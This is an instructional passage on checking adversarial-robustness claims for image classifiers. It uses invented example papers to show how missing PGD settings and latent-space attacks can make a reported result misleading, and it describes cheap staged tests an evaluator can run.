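A hypothetical paper reports "58% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-50 at ℓ∞, ε = 8/255" and claims a lead over a rival with 55% under PGD-50-10. It gives neither the step size nor the number of restarts. If the attack perturbed the pixels on the right scale, the result shows that robust accuracy on those test images is at most 58%, but it doesn't establish the lead. With a step size of 0.1/255, for example, 50 steps would move each colour value by at most five levels, so a run from the clean image could not reach the edge of the eight-level budget.

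If the code is public, the evaluator can read the two missing settings from it without any computation. Otherwise, the smallest useful test is one 50-step run with α = 2/255 on 1,000 random images, which takes at most 50,000 gradient computations. If the model does worse than the rival did on the same images under PGD-50-10, the evaluator can stop, because more restarts can only lower the model's accuracy. If the model is still ahead, nine more restarts take at most another 450,000 gradient computations. A clear lead in the paired comparison would then settle the doubt about the missing settings, although the rival could still come out ahead under AutoAttack.

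In another invented paper, the classifier is called "adversarially robust, with 81% accuracy when PGD-100 perturbs the last hidden layer by up to 0.1". This result shows only that, for 81% of the images, the attack found no error within that distance of the clean activations. As explained earlier, it doesn't measure robustness to changes in the image, even with 100 attack steps.

The evaluator can start with PGD-10 on the pixels of 200 random images, which takes at most 2,000 gradient computations. If only five images survive, accuracy on this sample is 2.5%, and allowing for sampling error, robust accuracy is very unlikely to exceed about 6%. That would refute any claim of robustness at this pixel budget. If most of the images survive, the short attack hasn't confirmed the claim, and the evaluator should continue with the full staged procedure.
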